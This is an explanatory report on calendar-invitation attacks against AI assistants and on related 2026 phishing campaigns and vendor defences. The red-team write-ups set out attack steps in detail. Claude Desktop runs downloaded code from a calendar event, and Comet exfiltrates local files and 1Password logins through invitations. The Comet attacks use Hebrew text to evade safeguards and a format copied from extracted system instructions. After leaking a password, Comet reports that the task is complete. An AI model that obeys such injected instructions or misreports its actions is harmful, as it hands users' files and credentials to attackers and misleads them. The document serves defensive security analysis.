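ChatGPT no longer needs developer mode to send email. OpenAI announced on March 18, 2026 that ChatGPT's built-in Google and Microsoft connections could change data as well as read it, according to AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Gets Write Access to Google and Microsoft Productivity Apps*. In May, OpenAI Academy's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) listed Gmail and Outlook among the services that ChatGPT can write to. A reviewer for iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT's new send email feature* then had ChatGPT send a few routine messages from his Gmail account. Before sending them, ChatGPT displayed a dialog that showed exactly what it planned to send.

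ChatGPT can use its calendar connection to check the user's availability and create events, according to OpenAI's *Plugins and skills*. OpenAI says that, with additional permissions, the Google Calendar connection also gives access to recordings and transcripts of Google Meet calls. A payload that once might have exposed the title of a confidential meeting could now target the meeting's transcript.

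Since August 28, 2026, subscribers on several paid plans have also been able to use more than one Google account in the same conversation, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included*. One of OpenAI's examples is a question about the day that draws on two calendars. This could weaken an employer's precautions. If Maya's company keeps strangers' events off her work calendar but her personal calendar accepts them, the fern club's description could enter the same conversation as her work email.

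ChatGPT can also start work without a question from the user. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that run when a new Gmail message arrives, which users can limit to certain senders or subjects. It does not list calendar events as triggers, but Google sends an email when it holds an invitation back from the calendar. A task that handles all new mail could therefore read the text of a stranger's invitation as soon as that email arrived. Nassi and colleagues had predicted attacks on assistants that process messages this way. If the task reaches an action that needs approval, it pauses until the user has reviewed the action.

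ChatGPT's ordinary connections now provide all the permissions that Miyamura's attack used. Whether the attack would work depends on how the current model responds to the payload and on which actions ChatGPT carries out without the user's confirmation.

### OpenAI's later protections

#### Approvals based on risk

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings:

| Setting | Reading the calendar | Sending an email |
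|---|---|---|
| Always ask | ChatGPT asks | ChatGPT asks |
| Allow read actions | No prompt | ChatGPT asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | No prompt if the action counts as low-risk | ChatGPT may ask or refuse if the action counts as higher-risk |
| Allow all actions | No prompt | No prompt for supported actions |

"Allow low-risk actions" is the default unless the user or an administrator changes it. It should produce fewer prompts than asking before every change, which partly answers Miyamura's objection, since users are more likely to take rare prompts seriously. It also makes the user dependent on how ChatGPT rates the risk of each action. OpenAI lists sending an email or invitation and creating a record among the actions that "may require additional review". That wording does not guarantee a prompt before ChatGPT creates a calendar event, and creating an event was the only action the January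 2026 attack on Gemini needed.

Some personal accounts also have an "Always allow" button, which stops repeated prompts for supported actions. OpenAI does not offer the button for actions that need extra safety review, and it does not offer members of organisation-managed workspaces a lasting "Always allow" choice.

#### Limits on where data can go

Organisations can restrict an action whatever the model or the user decides. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes parameter constraints, which are rules about the values ChatGPT may pass to a tool. An administrator on OpenAI's Enterprise plan could, for example, allow email only to addresses in the company's domain. That rule would have blocked the message to an outside address in Miyamura's attack, even if ChatGPT had read the payload and searched the inbox and the victim had clicked "approve".

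This addresses approval fatigue most directly because it does not depend on anyone paying attention. It would not stop a message to a colleague's account that the attacker had taken over. An administrator would also have to consider other ways data could leave, including the calendar. If ChatGPT can invite outside guests to an event, it can send them text in the description.

OpenAI also trains its models on large numbers of artificial attacks so that they prioritize instructions from OpenAI and developers over text in documents. According to the whitepaper, this has "measurably increased resistance" to prompt injection, but it does not include the measurements.

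#### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that turns off many of ChatGPT's external connections. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). It is meant to stop data from leaving ChatGPT, the last stage of a theft. Injected instructions can still reach the model and distort an answer, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, wrote that the approach "looks really good to me".

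According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*, Lockdown Mode on personal accounts blocks live access to connected services and any changes to them, but allows data that ChatGPT has already synced. OpenAI no longer offers syncing for Google apps to individual users, so turning the mode on would apparently disconnect their calendar. That would stop Miyamura's attack, but ChatGPT could no longer tell them what is on their calendar today. In managed workspaces, administrators can choose which apps and actions remain available, so they could let ChatGPT read the calendar but not send email.

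## Invitations read by browser and desktop agents

ChatGPT's calendar connection gives the model a fixed list of actions, such as checking availability or creating an event. An agent that operates a web browser can do almost anything the user can do on a site where they are signed in. An agent that runs programs on the user's computer can also reach files and system settings.

In early 2026, two security companies published attacks on browser and desktop agents that began with text in a calendar. LayerX, which sells browser security, got Anthropic's Claude to run code on a computer. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, took files and passwords through Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has a built-in assistant that reads pages and clicks for the user.

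### Running code through Claude Desktop

Extensions for Claude Desktop, the Claude application installed on a user's computer, are MCP servers that run on the same machine. According to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, they run without a sandbox, which would restrict their access to the rest of the computer. An extension can therefore read files, run system commands and use stored passwords, within the limits of the user's account.

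LayerX tested Claude with the Google Calendar connector and Desktop Commander, a tool that runs commands. The attack had four stages:

1. The calendar contained an event called "Task Management", with instructions to download some code and run it.
2. The user asked Claude to check their latest events and "take care of it for me".
3. Claude read the event and treated the instructions as the task.
4. Claude passed them to Desktop Commander, which downloaded the code and ran it.

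The event contained no hidden text or fake markers, which were unnecessary because the user had asked Claude to act on whatever the calendar contained. A question such as "what is on today?" gives a model much less reason to start a program.

LayerX's published test begins with the event already on the calendar and does not show it arriving from another account, although CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026) quotes the company as describing a "malicious Google Calendar invite". If the user had written the event, they might have wanted the code to run. A stranger would first have to get the event onto the calendar, which depends on the auto-add setting.

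LayerX counts more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions as affected. This attack could reach only those users who had both the calendar connector and an extension that can run commands, because an extension lets Claude use only the functions it offers. A note-taking extension, for example, would not let Claude run commands. LayerX does not report how many users had the connector and a suitable extension.

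#### The severity score

LayerX gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for security flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reported that Roy Paz, the company's principal security researcher, assigned the score himself.

*Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability*, an analysis by another security company, Geordie AI, puts the score between 7.6 and 8.0. It compares the case with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw that did score 10 because an attacker could run code by sending a request, without any action by a user. With Claude, the user has to turn on the calendar connector, install a tool that runs commands, grant permissions to both and then ask Claude to act on events. Geordie AI does not show how it arrived at its range.

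The attack depends on a request from the user, which is a good reason to score it below 10 and makes LayerX's term "zero-click" misleading. The other conditions mostly affect how many people are exposed. For someone who meets them all, the result is as bad as LayerX claims, because the attacker's code can do anything that person's account can.

### Taking local files through Comet

Web browsers can display files from the computer they run on, using addresses that begin with "file://". This is normally safe because only the user enters such addresses. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* reports that Comet's agent could open them too, without the user having to install anything or connect an account.

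Unlike LayerX, Zenity Labs did send an invitation. It used two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim:

1. The attacker's account sent an invitation to a job interview, with a believable agenda and names.
2. The user asked Comet to accept the meeting.
3. Comet read the full description. Below a long run of blank lines, it contained a false claim that the normal "Yes" button was broken and an instruction to accept through a website instead.
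4. The website presented a search through the computer's folders as part of accepting the meeting, in the form of a treasure hunt.
5. Comet found a file of dummy passwords and read it.
6. Comet opened a web address that included the file's contents, and the attacker's site recorded them.

The last step was the same method that leaked meeting titles through Gemini in 2025. The difference was how much the agent could read before it opened the address.

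The invitation contained only enough text to send Comet to the website, where the attacker had room for longer instructions and could change them at any time. Some of the text was in Hebrew, because Zenity Labs found that using another language made it easier to get past Comet's safeguards. The payload also used the same format as Comet's internal reminders, which the researchers had learned by extracting its standing instructions.

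Zenity Labs calls the technique *intent collision*. The agent combines the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan, so it treats opening a folder as a step towards accepting the meeting. The agent worked in a side panel while the user still saw their calendar. In one version of the attack, Comet displayed a warning after the data had been sent out, but it displayed none in the other version, which ran entirely in the background.

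This attack requires more from the victim than the attacks on Gemini, because the victim has to see the invitation and want to accept it. The attacker therefore needs a convincing pretext. A job interview would work well on a recruiter, who gets meeting requests from strangers every week.

The researchers did not publish a success rate, but they explain how an attacker could raise it. They sent invitations to their own test account and rewrote the payload until it worked across many ordinary requests. A real attacker could do the same before sending the target a single invitation. This testing could also draw attention, which Zenity Labs considers a good opportunity to catch attackers.

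### Taking over a 1Password account

The password manager 1Password stores a person's logins in an encrypted vault. In September 2025, it announced a partnership with Perplexity and an extension for Perplexity's Comet browser. A separate Zenity Labs report, also titled *PerplexedBrowser*, covers what an invitation could do when Comet and 1Password are used together.

Signing in to 1Password on a new device requires the account password and a Secret Key, a long code generated on the user's device. These protect well against a thief on another computer. But in the tested configuration, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the browser in to 1Password's website. Comet's agent could use that session without the password or the Secret Key.

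The researchers again used an invitation with harmless details at the top and a payload further down. When the user asked Comet to handle the meeting, the agent opened the vault, searched for a login, revealed the password and sent it to the attacker's site as part of a web address. It then reported that it had completed the task.

In a second version, Comet changed the account password to one the attacker had chosen. The change required the old password, which the extension filled in. Comet then sent the attacker the account's email address and Secret Key. With those and the new password, the attacker could sign in from another computer and read the entire vault.

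Multi-factor authentication, which requires another proof of identity such as a code from a phone, would have kept the attacker from signing in. An organisation's single sign-on would have stopped Comet from changing the password without an administrator's approval. Neither would have prevented the theft of individual logins from the unlocked vault.

In *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, Hall and Sen (2026) gave 1Password's view that the issue was an "ecosystem-level risk" and did not bypass any of the company's security controls. They added that the extension fills in passwords only on matching sites, gives access to one item at a time and cannot export a whole vault.

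These limits would not have contained the attack. The agent read the login on 1Password's own site, so it did not need to fill in a password anywhere else. The one-item limit also offers no protection once the attacker has taken over the account.

### What the companies changed

| Date | Local files | 1Password |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2025 | Zenity Labs reports the attack to Perplexity | |
| November 3 | | Zenity Labs reports the attack to both companies |
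| November 21 | Bugcrowd, which handles bug reports for companies, raises the severity to P1 | |
| November 24 | | 1Password concludes that its product has no vulnerability |
| December 4 | Perplexity acknowledges the report | Perplexity acknowledges the report |
| January 23, 2026 | Perplexity issues a fix | |
| January 27 | Zenity Labs reports a way round it | |
| January 30 | | 1Password publishes its advisory |
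| February 11 | Perplexity issues another fix | |
| February 13 | Zenity Labs confirms that it works | Perplexity introduces its protections |

Zenity (2026) disclosed the attacks on March 3 as part of a group of browser attacks that it calls PleaseFix and rates as critical. Perplexity had also classified the file attack as critical.

Perplexity responded to the file attack by blocking the agent from local addresses in the browser's code, while leaving users free to open them. Zenity Labs praised this because the block does not depend on the model's judgement. But the code has to recognise every form a local address can take. The January fix missed one, and Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes another bypass, which worked by changing the end of the address. Zenity also reported this second bypass to Perplexity, but does not say whether Perplexity fixed it.

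In response to the vault attack, Perplexity improved its detection of injected instructions, made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation, and let users block it from chosen sites. 1Password added an option to turn off automatic sign-in and recommended turning on the extension's prompts to confirm before it fills in a login, which appear in a window the agent cannot see. According to Zenity Labs, the two 1Password settings together would have prevented the attack, as would blocking Comet from 1Password's site. All three protections were off by default when Zenity Labs published its report.

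Zenity also reports attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Edge. In the attacks where Zenity says how the instructions were delivered, they came through an email, a link or planted browser history, not an invitation.

### How permissions set the scale of harm

An attacker could send much the same invitation in each of these cases. The damage depended on what the agent could access after reading it.

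| What the agent could use | What happened | What would have limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Comet with access to local files | A file's contents reached the attacker | Blocking the agent from local addresses |
| Comet with 1Password unlocked | A stored login reached the attacker | Barring the agent from 1Password's site |
| The same, on an account without multi-factor authentication | The attacker could take over the whole vault | Multi-factor authentication |
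| Claude Desktop with Desktop Commander | Code ran with the user's privileges | A confirmation prompt before each command |

Connecting both tools also lets Claude carry an instruction from a calendar invitation to Desktop Commander, which can run code. A user might reasonably judge each tool acceptable on its own, since the calendar connector can't run code and Desktop Commander doesn't read invitations.

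Geordie AI suggests running Claude Desktop in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates programs from the real one. Code from a malicious event would then damage only the simulated computer. The agent could still misuse its connected calendar and email accounts, because those are online.

### Who should keep the tools apart

Anthropic declined to fix what LayerX reported, saying it "falls outside our current threat model". A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that the victim must have installed the tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". In a statement in Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*, Anthropic added that the security boundary is "defined by the user's configuration choices".

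According to Geordie AI, a default installation of Claude Desktop cannot run code, and the calendar connector is off until the user enables it. In the Model Context Protocol project's setup guide, Claude Desktop asks for approval before every file operation. LayerX reports that its attack involved no confirmation prompt, but it does not describe the approval settings on the test computer. Both accounts can be true if the tester had already allowed the tools to run without asking.

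Users may not understand what they have agreed to. Anthropic's spokesperson recommended the same caution as with any third-party software, but the company's help page offers installation "as easily as browser extensions" from a directory of "Anthropic-reviewed tools". Browser extensions run in a sandbox, so the comparison could lead users to underestimate the risk. Desktop Commander's security policy, reproduced in Glama's *Claude Desktop Commander MCP*, describes the tool's restrictions as guardrails for the model rather than hardened security boundaries, and recommends Docker, which isolates programs, to anyone who needs security.

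Permission to run commands without asking the user applies to the tool, so it also covers a command that comes from a stranger's calendar event. The approvals that ChatGPT can remember work the same way.

LayerX argues that calendar data should never go automatically to a tool that runs code unless the user has given explicit, informed consent at least once. Anthropic also accepts that a user can authorise the transfer, so the two positions are closer than they appear. They disagree about whether installing and approving two tools separately counts as authorising their combined use. Separate approval seems a weak form of consent, because nothing in that process mentions calendar events as a source of commands.

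The experts CSO Online interviewed also disagreed. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, argued that agents are meant to chain actions together, so businesses should control which extensions they deploy. Rock Lambros of the security firm RockCyber replied that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, its programming tool, but had shipped Desktop Extensions without one. Lambros's argument is stronger, because an agent could still chain actions inside a sandbox or with a prompt before each command. Either measure would make some legitimate work slower or impossible, though, and Paz expected a fix to take weeks and require a full redesign.

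LayerX overstated the contrast with other products. Its head of product strategy, Eyal Arazi, told CSO Online that compromising an AI browser does not give access to the computer's files. When the article appeared on February 10, Perplexity knew that its first fix could be bypassed but had not yet issued the second. Zenity Labs had not yet published its findings, so Arazi may have had no way of knowing this.

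Anthropic's defence that users had combined the tools themselves would be much weaker for Comet, because the browser came with access to local files. Users did have to install 1Password's extension, but Perplexity and 1Password had promoted the combination as safer.

According to Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks*, administrators who run Claude Desktop on third-party platforms can lock each tool to "allow", "ask" or "blocked". If they set a tool that runs commands to "ask", employees would have to approve each command, whether it came from a calendar invitation or their own request, and could not turn the prompts off.

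1Password has since built a connection that lets Claude sign in to sites without seeing the login details. Claude requests access, the user approves the request in 1Password's desktop application, and 1Password fills in the details. An invitation could not make Claude reveal a password it has never received, but Claude can still act on the site once the user has approved the sign-in.

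## Malicious invitations sent to people in 2026

The attacks on Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Comet were all researchers' tests. Criminals also send malicious invitations, and they sent far more in 2026 than before, but the campaigns that security companies have described target people. They are a form of phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords, paying money or installing harmful software. An attack on an assistant also starts with a stranger's event on the calendar, so these campaigns show that criminals can already carry out the first step.

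### What the security companies counted

Check Point and Sublime Security, which both sell email security, reported steep growth in malicious invitations. *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (Zorz, 2026) gives Check Point's monthly counts, and TechRadar's *Keep seeing strange meetings and events in your calendar?* gives Sublime's growth rates from May onwards.

| Period in 2026 | Check Point's count of emails | Sublime's reported growth |
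|---|---|---|
| April | A few thousand | |
| June | | 282% over May |
| July | | 338% over June |
| August | | 1,216% over July |
| September | More than 118,000 | 1,426% over August, in the first half of the month alone |
| October 1–14 | More than 740,000 | |

Check Point recorded the most emails on October 8, almost 200,000, which was more than in all of September. Global Security Mag's *Gefälschte Kalendereinladungen zielen auf Tausende von Organisationen ab*, which presents Check Point's findings in German, dates the start of the surge to September 25. It also reports that a new detection layer built for this kind of attack identified more than 302,386 unique phishing emails sent to over 40,000 organisations.

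That total is hard to reconcile with the monthly counts, since September and the first half of October alone add up to more than 858,000. Check Point may have counted identical emails once in the smaller figure and every copy in the larger one. If Check Point started using the new detection layer partway through the year, some of the growth would come from better detection rather than more attacks.

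Sublime's growth figures don't agree with each other. The company projected a rise of about 33,000 percent from May to September, using an estimate of 2,852 percent for the whole of September over August. If the monthly rates are read as increases, they multiply to about 6,500 times the May level, or a rise of roughly 650,000 percent. If they are read as multiples, so that 282 percent means 2.82 times as many, they multiply to about 3,300 times the May level. That is about 330,000 percent, ten times the published figure, so the error may be a misplaced decimal point. The starting level also matters, because a company that saw very few such emails in May could report an enormous percentage from a modest number of attacks.

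Each company counts only the malicious invitations that its own customers receive and its own rules detect. ConsumerAffairs' *Fake Google Calendar entries give phishing scams a new way* notes that Sublime's August figure therefore does not measure attacks worldwide. Both companies also sell protection against malicious invitations, so they benefit when customers worry about these attacks.

Other evidence also suggests that malicious invitations are increasing, but doesn't confirm by how much. *Meeting-invite phishing is the latest cybersecurity threat* (Hurley, 2026) quotes a Google spokesperson who described a "definite uptick in the last year". At XiFin, a healthcare IT company, invitations made up about a tenth of phishing messages by January 2026, after being almost unknown there 18 months earlier. However, the head of security at the consultancy MorganFranklin Cyber told Hurley that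 his group had not noticed an increase.

The technique predates 2026. Check Point's *Google Calendar Notifications Bypassing Email Security Policies* (December 2024) described more than 4,000 phishing emails in four weeks that appeared to come from Google Calendar. The company's count for April 2026 was similar, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of email.

### Fake meetings that steal Microsoft passwords

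Check Point's figures come from several campaigns that try to steal Microsoft account passwords. According to TechRadar's *Fake calendar invites hit thousands of businesses in Microsoft credential phishing campaign*, some of the emails carry an .ics calendar file disguised as a meeting request or payment notice. A link in the event's description or location, or a QR code in the event, leads to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. Other emails put a link in the message itself. In one example, the "join" link for a fake Teams meeting led to a password-stealing page on another company's website.

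The calendar file is valid and exploits no software flaw, so it is hard for a security product to reject. Blocking the sender would not help much either. Check Point found that the 302,386 unique emails came from more than 247,270 addresses, an average of only slightly more than one per address.

Multi-factor authentication does not always protect a victim who reaches the fake page. Soundharya Bharani Poomalai, an analyst at the security company Barracuda, explains in TechRadar's *'It is significant, and it's something many organisations haven't accounted for'* that attackers can intercept the session data as well as the password. Session data keeps a browser signed in, so it can let an attacker in without another code. Fortra, another security company, describes a campaign that uses invitations about renewing a web domain. The victim signs in on Microsoft's real authentication page, and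 the attackers then steal the session.

A stolen account is also useful for sending more invitations. Hurley reported that employees at Wayne Transports, a company with about 225 email users, clicked meeting links in November 2025 and entered their details on copied login pages. The attackers then used the company's accounts to send spam and spread the attack. Invitations from a stolen account also get past Google's known-sender option, and the account could give an outsider the calendar access that an attack like Miggo's needs.

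### An invitation that leads to remote-access software

Sublime's example begins with a Google Calendar invitation from an ordinary Gmail account. It offered the target money, in the form of a supposed credit note. The attack then ran as follows, according to Zorz:

1. The target clicked a link in the invitation. Google had automatically rewritten the link to pass through google.com, which made it look more trustworthy.
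2. The link opened a page on Framer, a service for building websites without writing code.
3. The page offered a download of about 10 megabytes, and the target had to ignore the browser's warnings to get it.
4. The download installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate program that technicians use to control computers remotely. The attackers had configured it to give control to them.

With that control, attackers can steal passwords and documents or install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. In LayerX's attack on Claude Desktop, a calendar event also led to an outsider's code running on the computer. But LayerX needed Claude to pass an instruction to a tool that could run commands, while the attackers Sublime described had to persuade a person to click a link and dismiss a warning.

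The attackers paid nothing for the Gmail account, the invitation or the web page, and each came from a service with a good reputation. A filter that rates links by site reputation would check Google first and then Framer.

Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), a review of the second quarter, describes another campaign that used calendar invitations to deliver malware. The attackers placed saved emails inside other emails and sent the victim through a genuine Microsoft authentication address on the way to the malware. An automatic scanner has to get through each of these layers before it reaches anything harmful.

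### Fake bills and police calls

Some invitations contain no link. The security company Malwarebytes found calendar entries that appeared to come from its own billing department, ConsumerAffairs reported. The entries listed a fake charge of several hundred dollars for a subscription renewal and gave a phone number to call for a refund. Scammers could then pressure callers to reveal bank details, install remote-access software or send money.

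Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, from June 2026, confirms that the company investigated fake renewal notices in Calendar invitations. It also describes criminals who pose as police or labour ministries, mainly in South Asia, Southeast Asia and the Gulf. They register official-looking Google accounts in bulk, contact the victim through a messaging app and show them a meeting or calendar invitation from one of those accounts. In a video call, they then claim that the victim is under investigation and demand legal fees or bank details. The invitation makes the call look official, and the criminals do not need it to get past a filter.

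Google published no counts for either scheme. Its advisory is still useful evidence because Google runs the calendar service and can see the abuse directly.

### Why quarantining the email can leave the event

When an email security product recognises a malicious invitation, it normally quarantines the email, but the calendar may already have created a separate event from it. *Strengthening calendar security through enhanced remediation* (nithinnara, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, explains that Outlook creates the event while it delivers the email. Removing the email therefore used to leave the event and its links in place.

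The leftover event can be more persuasive than the original email. Zorz points out that people may find it later without knowing its context, think they forgot a meeting, and click the link to check. Fortra adds that the event's reminders keep appearing, which draws the victim's attention to it at a time the attacker chose.

An assistant would also read the leftover event. It could list a fake renewal notice and its phone number among the day's real appointments. This could happen even if the event contained no instructions for the assistant, so the person who wrote the notice would not need to know anything about AI.

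#### Microsoft's clean-up

Security staff who use Microsoft Defender can remove a malicious email in several ways, including moving it to the junk folder, Soft Delete (which leaves it recoverable), and Hard Delete. Since September 2025, Hard Delete has also removed the calendar entry that came with the email. According to Microsoft's *Hard delete action now removes calendar entries from malicious meeting invite emails* (2025), this change is on by default.

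Microsoft's new clean-up removes the calendar event only after a Hard Delete. An administrator who moves a phishing email to junk may believe the problem is over while the event is still on the calendar. Fortra's campaign took place after Microsoft's change, and its meetings remained on calendars after every action except Hard Delete.

Microsoft also acknowledges that an attacker can restore a deleted entry by sending the invitation again, and that Hard Delete does not remove events that users added themselves from an .ics file. The second limit affects the campaigns Check Point reported, where the event often arrives as an attachment that the recipient may add by hand.

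Someone also has to discover that the email is malicious before deleting it. In mid-2026, Microsoft extended a separate automatic scan to the Deleted Items folder, where Outlook moves some invitation emails after the user accepts them. This helps Defender find emails that users no longer see.

Check Point now offers its own feature that removes malicious events even when the product had already blocked the email, according to *Enhanced Protection for Calendar-Based Attacks in Microsoft 365 Emails*. Bill Holmberg, the IT director at Wayne Transports, instead turned off automatic processing of meeting requests in Outlook for every employee. He told Hurley that this only stops the automatic acceptance of invitations, so his team also trains employees to spot the threat.

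### Whether criminals have written invitations for assistants

The links, QR codes and phone numbers in these campaigns are all meant for a person to use. Google's June advisory also describes people being deceived, and does not mention assistants as targets. Miggo's calendar leak was a test by its own researchers.

Criminals seem to have started using indirect prompt injection in other settings. Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) reported in May that researchers had identified phishing campaigns that use it. Google's Andy Wen said in August 2025 that real cases were "exceedingly rare", but that remark is now harder to rely on. The Check Point report does not establish that anyone outside research has put such instructions in a calendar invitation.

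A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that nobody has used invitations to inject instructions into AI assistants. Poomalai says that email security often treats an .ics file as a calendar object and inspects it less closely than a message, even though the file can hold descriptions, locations and web addresses. Rapid7, a security company, says malicious invitations blend into legitimate business processes. A product that opens the file will probably look for a dangerous link or attachment. Miggo's payload contained neither, only a request to summarise some meetings and create an event.

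The victim might not report the attack. In Miggo's test, when the user asked about Saturday, Gemini replied that the time was free. Someone who receives a plausible answer like this has no reason to call the IT department.

The lack of reports is stronger evidence against large attacks than small ones. If, for illustration, one organisation in 20 would recognise a payload in an event's text, an attack on ten organisations would have about a 60 percent chance of going unnoticed. With 100 organisations, the chance would fall below 1 percent. A campaign on the scale of Check Point's 40,000 organisations would almost certainly be discovered, but a few attacks on chosen executives could easily stay hidden.

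Criminals who send invitations in bulk also have reason to target people rather than assistants. A fake bill can work on anyone who reads their calendar, while an attack on an assistant also depends on what the victim has connected to it, what they ask it, and how the model responds. But an attacker can target both with little extra effort by putting a phone number for the person and an instruction for the assistant in the same event description.

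Google and OpenAI are better placed than email security companies to find malicious invitations, because their systems process both the event's text and the tool calls that follow. If either company published a count of payloads found in real calendars, that would be much stronger evidence than the absence of cases in reports about email.

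## How Google changed the handling of invitations

Gemini's classifiers and confirmation prompts protect only people who use Gemini. Someone who connects Google Calendar to ChatGPT or Claude depends on OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. Calendar's own controls can help users of all three assistants, because an event that Calendar holds back normally doesn't reach the software that reads the calendar.

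After the 2025 demonstrations, Google first recommended the known-sender option, which it had offered since 2022. *Gmail hit by AI prompt injection attack via calendar* (Gülen, 2025) reported on September 15 that Google called the option an effective way to keep malicious invitations off the calendar. Miyamura had posted his video of ChatGPT leaking email three days earlier. ChatGPT belonged to a competitor, so the calendar was the only part of the attack that Google could change.

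Users had to turn on the Calendar setting that kept strangers' events out. The article wrongly implies that it was on by default, saying that the attack is less likely to work unless the user has interacted with the attacker or "changed this default setting". A reader who trusted the article and left the settings alone would still have been exposed.

Google fixed the flaw behind the January 2026 leak in Gemini, but a stranger's event could still reach the calendar. In *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk*, Captain (2026) argued that the larger problem remained because apps automatically trust incoming information and pass it to AI tools that act on personal data. Google added two controls to Calendar in August 2026.

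### Limits set by administrators

Until August 2026, an organisation's administrator could set a default but not enforce it. According to Google's *Automatically add events to calendars*, the default applied to new calendars and to existing ones whose owners had not chosen a setting. An employee who had chosen "From everyone" could therefore keep receiving strangers' events even if the administrator set a stricter default.

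Since August 14, administrators have been able to limit which of the three options their users can choose. Suitebriar's *Google Workspace Updates Weekly Recap August 10th* reproduces Google's notice of the change. Administrators can set different limits for different departments or groups, according to thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, a summary of the full announcement. A company could remove "From everyone" for its finance staff and keep it for recruiters, who need to hear from people they have never met.

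Exame's *Convites desconhecidos no Google Agenda* (2026) explains that employees can tell a limit applies because an option has disappeared from their menu. Administrators can now apply a rule even to users who had chosen a weaker setting. Exame describes this change as extending rules from new accounts to all users, which is slightly inaccurate because the old system already covered existing users who had never changed the setting.

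The change does nothing until an administrator uses it. According to thenote.app, the new control starts at "From everyone".

### Blocking a person

On August 18, Google began letting Calendar users block an organiser. According to its Workspace Updates blog, blocking someone removes "the current event" and stops new invitations from that person.

The "current event" is the one from which the user blocks the organiser. According to Google's help page, other invitations from that person stay on the calendar until the user deletes them. Android Authority instead reported in *Google Calendar finally lets you ban that co-worker who's always spamming you* (2026) that blocking removes all events from the blocked person.

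The difference matters if an attacker has sent several invitations. The 2025 leak of meeting titles required two invitations, and an attacker can also send harmless events to push the payload out of sight. If Maya opened one of the harmless events and blocked the gardening club from there, the event with the payload would stay on her calendar, where her assistant could still read it.

A block applies to the whole Google account. According to Glow Connect's *Managing unsolicited event invitations in Google Calendar*, someone the user has blocked in another supported Google product also cannot send them Calendar invitations.

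Users can block someone from Calendar only on a computer, and only if that person has a Google account. For other senders, Google recommends blocking the address in Gmail, which also prevents their emails from creating events.

Google lists several other limits, and two of them could help an attacker:

- If the blocked person updates an earlier event, Gmail may still notify the user. Blocking the email address as well prevents this.
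- A blocked person keeps any access to the user's calendar that the user previously gave them.

The January 2026 attack relied on that kind of access, since Gemini wrote its summary of private meetings into an event on the victim's calendar. If the victim later blocked the colleague responsible, the colleague could still open the calendar and read the summary, so the victim would also have to delete the event or change the sharing settings.

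Blocking is awkward for people whose calendars someone else manages. A secretary can't block an organiser on an executive's behalf. And if the executive blocks a secretary at another company, Calendar also rejects the invitations that secretary sends for their employer, even though the executive hasn't blocked the employer.

At launch, the feature was available to organisations on Google Workspace and to subscribers of Workspace Individual, a paid plan for people who work alone. Free personal accounts were not listed, according to thenote.app's *Managing unsolicited event invitations with user blocking in Google Calendar*. Administrators cannot control the feature, so a security team that identifies a malicious organiser cannot use it to block them for all employees at once.

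### Easier ways to join an outsider's call

Another change from August 2026 made invitations from outside more convenient. Google announced that when an event arrives from a system such as Outlook, Calendar now looks in the event's description and location for the details of a Microsoft Teams, Zoom or Webex call and displays them as a "Join video call" button. The feature is on by default, includes personal accounts and has no administrator control.

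The button saves guests from searching a long description for a link, but it also appears on invitations from dishonest organisers. According to Google's announcement, the feature supports only three services, which should exclude many imitation sites, but a genuine Zoom link can still lead to a meeting run by an attacker. Google's June advisory described fake police officers who also relied on a real video call.

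### Whether Google made these changes because of AI

Google has not presented either new control as a defence against prompt injection. Its announcement of the blocking control refers to "repeated calendar spam and unwanted invitations". According to thenote.app's summary, Google introduced the administrator limits because of the security risk of malicious content in invitations. Such content could include a prompt injection payload, but it could also be an ordinary phishing link, and the growth in phishing by invitation would be reason enough for both changes.

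Gülen reported in September 2025 that Google recommended the known-sender option when asked about an attack on an AI assistant, which is more direct evidence of a connection. Google seems to know that Calendar's settings affect prompt injection, but it seems to have developed the August controls mainly to deal with spam, or at least to have presented them that way.

Meanwhile, Google added another place to ask Gemini about calendars. From August 26, Ask Gemini in Google Chat could search a user's Gmail, Drive and Calendar and schedule meetings, according to Google. It took over many functions of an older Gemini panel in Chat, so not all of this was new. But when people use it to plan their day, Gemini may read event descriptions written by strangers, which could contain injected instructions.

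### The default in late 2026

"From everyone" still appears to be the default for both organisations and personal accounts. For organisations, the best evidence is that the administrator control starts at that option. An employee's default may be stricter if their administrator has changed it.

The evidence about the default setting for personal accounts comes from the press. Techlicious' *Google Calendar is adding scam billing notices to your schedule* reported in mid-2026 that Calendar adds strangers' invitations unless the user has changed the setting. Infobae's *Cómo evitar que un desconocido te llene el calendario del celular* described the default the same way on November 13, 2026. Infobae cites Techlicious elsewhere in the article, so the two may not be independent. Google's help page lists the three options without marking one as the default.

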